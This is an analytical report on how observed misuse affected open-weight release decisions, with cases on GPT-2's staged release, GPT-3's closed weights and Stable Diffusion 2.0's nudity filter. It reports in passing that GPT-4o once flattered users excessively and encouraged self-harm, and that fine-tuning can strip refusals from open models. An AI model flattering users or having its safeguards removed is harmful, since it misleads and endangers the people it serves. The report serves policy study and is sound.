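# Whether Observed Misuse Has Changed Open-Weight Developers' Later Release Decisions

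## What developers can still decide after releasing weights, and how to tell whether misuse changed it

Open weights are the trained parameters of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI have all released open-weight models. Many developers, including some of these, keep the weights of other models on their own servers, and people can use those models only through a website or a programming interface. Both kinds of model attract misuse, but a developer can do little about misuse of an open model because nobody can recall published weights. After learning of the misuse, the developer can still decide whether and how to release its next model.

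### What a developer publishes and gives up

Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that a model uses to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, the model runs on a vast number of examples, and the weights are adjusted until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases described as open leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still change it.

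Changing a released model costs much less than building one. People usually do it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. A hobbyist can use fine-tuning to teach a model a neglected language, and someone else can use it to remove the model's refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

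The same paper illustrates irreversibility with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenAI could delete its page there, but people would still have their copies and could pass them on. Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point where anyone could stop the copying.

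A takedown request can be sent to a data centre that hosts a copy of a model, but there is no outside host to contact when someone runs a small model on a laptop. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses control of the model and can no longer see how people use it. Hosted access, where customers use the model on the developer's servers, lets the developer check who they are, look for abuse in their requests and close their accounts. People who run open weights on their own machines send the developer no data, which is one reason open weights appeal to hospitals and banks with confidential records, and also to fraudsters. The developer can see how often people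 download the model from its official page. Beyond that, it depends largely on what others find and report, so it may have heard of no misuse only because nobody has looked. One outside source is the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which Casper and colleagues cite for evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

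### The options that remain

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a government research team's survey of the available methods, covers most of what a developer can still do. With licensing added, there are six options:

- Withdraw its own copies. Halting downloads slows the spread of a model without ending it. The developer can also publish a safer replacement, in the hope that people will abandon the old version sooner.
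- Change the next licence. Many licences contain an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses. A developer can add to the list or narrow the group of people who may use the model, but such terms are hard to enforce against someone who ignores them.
- Filter the next training set, so that the model never learns the unwanted material. The Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found filtering more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training.
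- Add safeguards. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or ship it with a separate filter. Users can switch off the filter, and the Institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo the refusals within minutes.
- Limit access to the next model. A developer can admit vetted users first, offer hosted access only, or publish in stages and watch what happens at each (OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019).
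- Keep the next weights closed. This is a strong defence against many later harms, and it deprives everyone else of the research and private use that open weights allow.

Filtering training data looks like the most promising of these options for a developer who wants to keep releasing weights. According to Casper and colleagues, it holds up best when the developer removes a whole scientific or engineering domain, and does much less against a general tendency such as toxicity. A filtered model can also use information that a user supplies. In one experiment they describe, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions on the subject when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer.

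Withdrawal is a response to misuse of an existing model, while the other five options mostly concern the next one. A developer can easily do one without the other. It might withdraw a model within days of a bad headline and release the successor a year later on the same terms. Or it might leave the old model available, reasoning that everyone who wants a copy already has one, and build the successor differently. Only a change to the successor shows that misuse affected a later release, though a withdrawal is still worth recording as evidence that the developer was paying attention.

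### Four questions for every case

A decision that comes after misuse may have nothing to do with it. Four questions help to separate the cases:

1. Had someone observed misuse, or only predicted it?
2. Did the developer's later decision differ from its earlier one?
3. Did the developer name the misuse as a reason?
4. Would competition, law, money or user complaints explain the change as well?

Observed misuse is harmful or forbidden use of a released model that someone has recorded. A laboratory test in which researchers coax a model into writing malware is evidence of what the model can do, but it does not show that anyone has misused the model that way. A report of misuse also cannot explain a decision that the developer made before the report existed. It helps to know who observed the misuse, because a developer can act on a journalist's findings only if it learns of them.

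To show that a developer changed its decision, we need to know what it did for its previous release. Licences are easy to compare because developers publish them, but training data are much harder. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards, the documents published alongside models, often omit how much data the developer filtered. A company that announces a filter for its second model may have used a similar one for its first.

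A developer's own explanation is the most direct evidence of its motive, but it can be unreliable. Companies like to present commercial decisions as responsible ones. They may also have legal reasons not to mention harm their product has done, so their silence is little evidence that misuse didn't affect the decision.

Other causes of a change in release decisions are nearly always present. A company may close its weights because rivals are copying its work or because it wants to charge for access. It may loosen or tighten a licence because customers complained about the old one. Law alone can also cause a change. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, which can include recalling a model. A developer who changed its releases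 around either date may have been responding to regulation rather than to any particular misuse.

The answers show whether the link between observed misuse and a later decision is stated or inferred. A link is stated if the developer names the misuse as a reason for the decision. It is inferred if the decision follows the misuse and fits it, but the developer does not give the misuse as a reason.

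Suppose a company called Alder publishes the weights of a text model, and a consumer group then documents that online sellers are using it to write fake product reviews. Alder releases its next model under a licence that prohibits this use. If Alder says it added the clause because of the group's findings, the link between the misuse and the new clause is stated, but if it says only that it has "updated its terms", the link is inferred.

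A stated link may be no stronger than an inferred one. If a law against fake reviews had come into force a month before Alder's second release, Alder would have needed a clause against them anyway, whatever it said about the consumer group. An inferred link can be fairly convincing if the change is narrow, comes soon after the report and addresses the specific abuse reported. It gets weaker as the change gets broader, because a general tightening of terms would fit almost any motive.

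### What developers promise to watch

Several large developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. These often include a promise to keep monitoring models after release. Meta, which has published open models for years, says in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) that "it is necessary to observe models in their deployed context" to keep the framework up to date. The first version, the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), contains the same words.

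The 2026 version goes further. Meta commits to updating a model's published risk report promptly if that model is involved in a major incident. When assessing the remaining risk before a new deployment, it also considers reported incidents from other relevant models. If Meta follows this procedure, misuse of one model could directly affect the release of another.

There are two reasons not to expect too much of Meta's framework. First, it deals with catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. Much of the reported misuse, such as sexual images of a classmate or a cloned voice in a single fraud, is too small to count, and Meta handles it through other processes. Second, Meta promised to observe its models before it had good methods for observing the open ones. In 2025 it listed better methods for "post-release monitoring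 of open source AI models" among the research still to be done, and in 2026 better monitoring after deployment was still on the list.

Developers who sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, agree to monitor their most powerful models after release and to report serious incidents. But Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. For open weights, the Code emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the businesses that build on the model.

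### Watching first and restricting later: the NTIA report

The US government considered whether to apply the same idea to open weights in general. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department for advice on powerful models whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published its answer in July 2024. It considered restricting the publication of weights, and accepting or promoting openness, but recommended monitoring the models while preparing to act.

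NTIA reasoned that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions but did not rule out future ones. A ban would also have cut off much of the evidence, since researchers learn about open models largely by studying existing ones. NTIA therefore proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a threshold is crossed. The test was marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models, search engines and other technology already pose.

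An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. Officials would assess how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person could buy the materials, then use both answers to find a response in a grid. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier who faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If the person would need a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, the recommended response is to do nothing.

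Nobody can withdraw weights once they are released, so evidence of harm may arrive too late to be useful. NTIA conceded that proof of a risk might appear only after a model with the dangerous capability was already out. It proposed monitoring closed models, which usually acquire a new capability first, so that the government could act before open models caught up. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months for it, which is not long for a government to gather evidence, agree on a rule and enforce it. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

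Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should demonstrate that a powerful model is safe before publishing it, rather than wait for proof of harm. Widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had not occurred when they wrote in July 2025, but they warn against treating that as evidence of safety. Their argument is strongest for rare and enormous harms, because the first clear case may be a disaster. It is weaker for common abuses such as fraud or fake images, where early cases are bad for the victims but developers can still learn from them what to change in the next model.

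The government hardly tested NTIA's approach. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and six months later Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American framework specifically for open-weight models. Companies could still largely decide for themselves whether to publish their next set of weights, and on what terms.

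## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, saying people might misuse it. Over the next nine months it published the model in four sizes, smallest first, and between releases it looked for signs that people were misusing the published versions. It found very little and released the full version in November. Because OpenAI had said beforehand that misuse could change its plans, readers can compare its decisions with its findings.

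GPT-2 can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening in a matching style, though not reliably. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the model, reported that a good sample took a few tries and that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water.

The size of a model is the number of its parameters, another word for weights. Larger versions of GPT-2 wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to people with bad intentions as well. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the report in which OpenAI and its research partners described the process, give this timeline:

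| Date | Model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | A research paper |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August 2019 | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

(OpenAI's early posts put the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. They are the same models.)

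In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted the term "staged release," and MIT Technology Review reported this as a revision of its stance. Staged release was meant to give people time to study each model and the effects of its release before the next one came out.

### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI named four dangers in February: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-produced spam and phishing. These were predictions, since nobody outside the company had the weights yet and there was no misuse to observe.

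Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, traces the worry about GPT-2 to OpenAI staff trying the model out. A senior member of the company, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people warning against a release before the US midterm elections of November 2018. That winter, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and the samples alarmed colleagues.

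Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model was also partly symbolic, meant to start changing how researchers publish before more dangerous models arrived. In January 2019 Google researchers had mentioned generating realistic long articles as a possible use of a similar system, and OpenAI wanted to shape the discussion before anyone else did.

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the caution.

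### Watching the forums

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was curious or ideologically driven people with little technical knowledge, the middle tier was programmers who could build a spam tool, and the highest was well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers working for a government. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It could hope to find amateurs and moderately skilled programmers there, but was unlikely to find government hackers.

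People on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2, though less so by mid-May. They showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI attributed their discussion to the press coverage in February. OpenAI found a few explicit plans for misuse but no clear sharing of malicious code. By November it had also seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no one writing the software to do it. When it released the full model, OpenAI wrote, "We've seen no strong evidence of misuse so far."

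OpenAI had good reason to word this carefully, since it acknowledged in the same announcement that it "cannot be aware of all threats". It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and said that it could not devote significant resources to fighting the most capable groups. It also would not have noticed a spammer who downloaded the model and told nobody.

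OpenAI continued to watch for misuse. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported fewer experiments with misuse since the spring of 2019 and "no successful deployments". OpenAI had also consulted professional threat analysts, who saw no discernible difference in the operations that might have benefited from language models. As far as anyone could tell, the November finding therefore held for at least some months.

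### What the partners found

OpenAI also gave four outside groups access to unreleased versions of GPT-2. Under the contract, a partner had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The University of Oregon studied bias in GPT-2's output, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked after the model was fine-tuned. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism and Cornell University did the work most closely related to misuse.

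The Middlebury researchers wanted to know whether an extremist group could use GPT-2 to write propaganda. They collected four sets of texts: manifestos by white supremacist mass shooters, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist works by authors such as Lenin and Mao. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. They prompted every copy with the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and fed the last sentence of each output back in to get a longer text. They collected about 50 of these longer texts from each copy.

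There is no accepted way to score ideology, so the researchers measured vocabulary. They looked for the terms most distinctive of each copy's output and checked whether a program that groups texts by topic would separate the four ideologies, which it largely did. The copies sometimes strayed from the ideology they were trained on. One trained on the white supremacist manifestos produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos recites its opponents' arguments before rejecting them.

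The researchers demonstrated what GPT-2 could do after fine-tuning, but they had found no extremist group fine-tuning it. They had also not yet run a planned survey on whether people could tell the fake texts from real ones.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their first experiments, a person picked the most readable outputs, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

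The second study had no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, each starting from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

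The 355 million parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774 million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, although 19 of the full model's 200 readers gave it top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774 million model. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

OpenAI said these scores made it more inclined to release the full model, since it was hardly more convincing than the one already out. That reasoning is fair but limited. The scores rose more between the 355 million and 774 million parameter models, and the study reporting that increase was dated October, two months after OpenAI had released the 774 million model. A developer that compares each version only with the last one it published can release several small increases without ever considering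 the total.

### Detecting machine-written text

GPT-2's release would matter less if websites could reliably detect its writing. OpenAI's first detector looked at which words and pairs of words a text contained. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for the largest model rose to 93% when GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, but an abuser could avoid that setting. Fine-tuning also made detection harder. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, detection based on the original model was right 76% of the time.

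The detector released with the full model in November was about 95% accurate. In August, OpenAI had said that a detector in actual use would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. At 95%, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If a website receives 1,000 posts, 10 of them written by GPT-2, a detector that is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds will catch nine or ten of the GPT-2 posts and wrongly flag about 50 written by people.

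The Middlebury group tested a different detector on its extremist texts and found that the detector missed most of them. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred could give investigators reason to suspect an account or network. OpenAI concluded that detectors would have to be used alongside human judgement and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address. It published its own detector for researchers, aware that people could use it to practise evading detection.

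### Other people build their own

Withholding GPT-2 could work only until someone else released a similar model, and several groups were able to do so. In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model they designed to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They did not post the largest version online at first, but they gave it to researchers who requested it by email.

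In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and meant to publish it. Leahy told Shevlane that the project took about 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google provided free. OpenAI's policy staff explained their worries to him in a call but did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did, arguing that although GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless, AI developers needed to get used to respecting each other's caution. Leahy kept his model private, and it later turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's.

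Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their model on 22 August. Its reported results were generally slightly worse than those of the full GPT-2 and better than those of the 774-million-parameter version. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, most of it on experiments they didn't need, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could train the model for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce released a model that was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. The Grover team then released its largest model, pointing out that similar ones were already available.

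Some companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face and AI21 held back their larger models, and NVIDIA published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model but not its weights. Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed a malicious actor's access to a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months.

### Did the findings change anything?

When OpenAI released the 774 million parameter model on 20 August, it said that it expected to publish the full model in a few months. It explicitly left that plan open to revision, saying that a partner's findings "or malicious usage of our 774M model, could change this".

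No serious misuse came to light, so OpenAI never had to keep this promise, and there is no way to know whether it would have stopped the release. It also never said how much misuse, or what kind, would be enough. Solaiman and colleagues promised only that misuse in the wild "will affect the timing of our release decisions", because others could copy the model even if OpenAI held it back. By that reasoning, evidence of misuse would only have delayed the release.

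In August, OpenAI said that research on convincing fake text had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. The Middlebury group's demonstration with extremist texts did not delay the final release either. Each new size appeared about three months after the last, as one would expect if OpenAI were following a timetable. Three months is also not long for research of this kind, which can take months and sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper on ways of publishing AI systems.

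OpenAI gave another reason for completing the release in November. It said that although larger models than GPT-2 had come out since August, it had "continued with our original staged release plan" to give other developers a complete example to learn from. The Brown students' model also helps explain the release. It appeared two days after OpenAI set its August condition, and anyone could then download it as a close substitute for the full GPT-2. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release.

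The lack of observed misuse probably mattered. OpenAI cited it in 2019 and went further in a submission to the US government, saying that seeing no significant misuse "gave us the confidence to openly release the full model weights" (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI has therefore explicitly linked the release to an absence of misuse, not to misuse it observed. The finding removed an objection to a release OpenAI already planned, at a time when withholding the model was achieving less and less. If spammers had started using the 774 million parameter model in September, OpenAI might well have waited longer, though it is hard to see what waiting would have achieved once Salesforce's model was available.

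People who took part still disagree about what to learn from the episode. In March 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, responded that OpenAI had released the model in steps "with lessons shared at each step", and accused the company of now treating caution as a mistake unless someone could prove an imminent danger (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, in 2024 compared the decision to a trader being right about the future but wrong about the timing. By then, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

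### Why OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights

OpenAI was more restrictive with GPT-3 in 2020 than it had been with GPT-2, although it had just spent nine months looking for misuse of GPT-2 and found hardly any. It did not publish the weights of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. From June, customers could apply for hosted access through an API (application programming interface).

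OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models through a hosted service instead of releasing the weights. The revenue would help pay for its research. Smaller businesses could use the service, whereas few companies could run such large and expensive models themselves. OpenAI could also respond to misuse more easily, since a developer cannot adjust access to an open model that "turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI reviewed each customer's product before it went live, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. It said it would cut off anyone using the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

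GPT-3's size explains why OpenAI offered a hosted service, but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have released them as well. The other two reasons do require closed weights, because a company with a free copy of GPT-3 has little need to pay OpenAI for access, and a spammer with a copy can keep using it even if OpenAI closes their account.

Good evidence supports the commercial motive. OpenAI listed it first, and in September 2020 it announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Publishing the weights would have given away what Microsoft was licensing. Microsoft had also provided a supercomputer for OpenAI's work, and TechTalks, a technology site, took the arrangement as a sign that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) began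 by contrasting OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold its text generator for fear of misuse with its new plan to sell it.

The concern about misuse may have been sincere. OpenAI had worried about disinformation before it had a product to sell, and GPT-3 wrote much better than GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers judged the threat from forum users "not immediate" but warned that more reliable models could change this. GPT-3 was also far more expensive to copy, so withholding it would keep it from abusers for longer than the few months gained with GPT-2. Withholding it would also keep it from competitors for longer, so the safety and commercial motives are hard to separate.

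After GPT-2, OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some models, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, while selling access to its most capable language models. A desire to protect its main product explains this pattern at least as well as concern about misuse does. Observed misuse of GPT-2 cannot explain it, because OpenAI had found so little. At most, OpenAI was acting on misuse it predicted from a stronger model.

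Hosting GPT-3 let OpenAI see much more of how people misused it. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. People who did the same with GPT-2 on their own computers might have had no reason to mention it on a forum. GPT-2's clean record in 2019 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, even allowing for GPT-3 being more capable and so more tempting to abuse.

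OpenAI also used what it learned from its customers when building later models. It had developed tools to recognise hate speech, erotic content and other material that broke its rules, and it used them to filter the later models' training data. It admitted that it could have filtered GPT-3's data more aggressively. It ended the waiting list for the API once it was more confident of catching abuse. These decisions all concerned models on its own servers. OpenAI returned to open-weight language models only in 2025, the year its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been "on the wrong side of history" about sharing its technology openly (Fortune, 2025).

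## Stable Diffusion 2: nude images removed from the training data

On 22 August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could do the same, but it ran only on OpenAI's servers and under the company's rules. Stability AI "released the whole thing" (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), so anyone with a good enough graphics card could run the model on their own computer.

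Within days of Stable Diffusion's release, people were using it to make fake nude pictures of celebrities. Three months later, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0, and its chief executive said the aim was to prevent sexual images of children. Users complained, and about two weeks after releasing version 2.0, the company released version 2.1 with a much looser filter on the training data.

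### Early misuse and early warnings

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with two safeguards. Its licence prohibited certain harmful uses, and a filter blocked finished pictures that looked sexual. Users had the code, so they could switch the filter off.

Misuse began before the official release. Stability AI had shared the weights with academic researchers, and someone leaked them. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan reportedly made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model, according to an entry dated 17 August in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Two days after the official release, Reddit banned three of its forums for sexual images made with Stable Diffusion. In *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art*, Baio (2022) reproduced Reddit's notice for one of the forums, which cited its rules against intimate images shared without consent,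 and presumed that a flood of fake celebrity nudes had led to the bans. In September CSET reported that people had quickly built versions without the filter and were sharing pornographic pictures, some of real people, on 4chan and Reddit.

The early reports do not record a case of someone using Stable Diffusion to make pornographic images of real children. Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to the White House in September asking it to consider export controls on models like Stable Diffusion. Her letter, reproduced by the political archive Vote Smart, described generated photos of violently beaten Asian women and repeated the reports of pornography showing real people. On children, she cited no case and wrote only that it was "both plausible and probable" that people had made pornographic images of real minors on their own computers. She added that the extent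 was unknowable because the model was open. FAI's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a think tank's reply to the letter, opposed her position, as its title suggests.

Eshoo may well have been right, since anyone making such images at home had good reason to hide them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of Stable Diffusion as popular for producing this material, but that evidence came after the 2022 decision.

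Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, had expected some misuse. Baio quotes an interview from before the release in which Mostaque said that people use technology in horrible ways but that the benefits would "far outweigh any negativity". He called OpenAI's precautions "paternalistic".

By October he was under more pressure. In imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, a transcript of a session with users, he said the developers wanted more time before the next release because of "edge cases of danger". He complained about Eshoo's letter and about moves in the European Parliament, and said the company had taken legal advice. He thought that "if it's legal, then it should be allowed", and that developers should take at least some steps against illegal images. Eshoo's letter described the reported misuse, so he almost certainly knew of it before version 2.0 came out.

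### What a threshold of 0.1 removes

Stability AI released version 2.0 on 24 November. Like its predecessor, it was trained on captioned images from LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion web images. LAION, the non-profit that assembled the dataset, also provided a classifier that estimates the probability that an image is unsafe, which here mostly means pornographic. Stability AI removed images that scored above 0.1. The model card, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* reproduces, calls this threshold "conservative".

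The invented scores below show how the threshold works. The last column gives the result for 0.98, the threshold Stability AI adopted in December.

| Image | Score | Kept at 0.1? | Kept at 0.98? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain lake | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Family eating dinner | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Swimmers on a beach | 0.20 | No | Yes |
| Renaissance painting of Venus | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| Topless magazine photo | 0.95 | No | Yes |
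| Hardcore pornography | 0.99 | No | No |

If the classifier's estimates are accurate, about 200 of every 1,000 images that score 0.20 are unsafe, so a developer who drops all 1,000 also loses about 800 harmless ones. Most of the harmless images will show people, because a classifier seldom flags landscapes as pornography. A developer might accept that loss if it thought that keeping an unsafe image did far more harm than losing a harmless one.

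Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the component that interprets the user's prompt. Earlier versions used OpenAI's encoder, which had learned the names of many celebrities and artists from data that OpenAI never published. LAION's replacement recognised far fewer of them, so users found it harder to make realistic pictures of celebrities, and the phrase "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", popular for fantasy art, stopped working. Mostaque said that nobody had filtered out the artists. The new encoder may have hindered fake celebrity pornography as much as the nudity filter did, but Mostaque presented it as a way to know and control what the model had learned.

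### "Can't have kids & nsfw in an open model"

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the official announcement, mentioned the filter in half a sentence and gave no reason for it. Mostaque explained it on the company's Discord chat server, and The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quoted him: "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model", so "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw." (NSFW, "not safe for work", is internet shorthand for sexual or otherwise offensive material.)

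His argument is based on these models' ability to combine ideas. A model that has seen horses and astronauts can draw an astronaut on a horse, although no such photograph exists. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce child sexual abuse material without ever having seen any. Creţu and colleagues explain that deleting known abuse images from the training data is therefore not enough. A later audit also found suspected abuse images in LAION's dataset. Stability AI could block abusive requests on its own website, but not on other people's computers.

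Mostaque clearly stated his motive in this remark, but he did not link the filter to observed misuse. He described what people could do with an open model and mentioned no case in which someone had done it. He also named the one danger that the early reports had only warned about.

The fake celebrity nudes on 4chan and Reddit were probably not Mostaque's main concern. He said that removing images of children instead would have been acceptable, but that would not have helped the adult women in those pictures. The fakes may still have influenced him, since they appeared before the filter and a filter against nudity fits them well.

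Several other motives would explain the filter too:

- Sexual images of children are illegal in many countries, and Mostaque had already said that the company should act against illegal content.
- Eshoo had asked the government to restrict the model, and Mostaque told users that the company was "working hard to avoid that".
- Some users had disliked the nudity. Mostaque said in October that early versions often produced topless women when people had asked only for a picture of a woman.

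In *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, Meyer (2022) presented the changes as a response to criticism of earlier versions. Meyer also thought it reasonable to assume that fear of lawsuits prompted the changes affecting artists and celebrities. When The Verge asked Mostaque about legal challenges, he did not answer.

A change in who was responsible complicates the comparison between the two versions. In its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to NTIA, Stability AI says that a research group at LMU Munich released version 1.0, the company Runway released 1.5, and Stability AI took over exclusive development only with version 2.0. Stability AI may therefore not have made the earlier decision about training data alone. There was still some continuity, since Robin Rombach, who co-led the original work, also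 led version 2.

Observed misuse probably had an indirect effect. The celebrity pictures helped prompt Eshoo's letter, which alarmed the company and made it more careful about the next release. This inferred link is of moderate strength and depends on political pressure as much as on the misuse itself.

### Users object and Stability AI loosens the filter

Many users hated version 2.0. "They have nerfed the model," one wrote on Reddit, using gamers' slang for "weakened", and others called the filter censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion, which made pornography with the model, planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Users also had complaints unrelated to pornography. One critic quoted by Creative Bloq said the filter "got triggered by every other classical painting". According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, the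 loss of artists' names angered people most.

Mostaque defended the filter at first. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported his reply that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that included both children and sexual content. He also compared the model to a pizza base, since anyone who wanted nudity could add it back by fine-tuning.

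Version 2.1 followed on 7 December, thirteen days after version 2.0. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters." It said the old setting had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate good pictures of people. It said the new setting still removed adult content, but with fewer false positives. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, described the original filter as "overly aggressive". Stability AI's post did not mention children or misuse.

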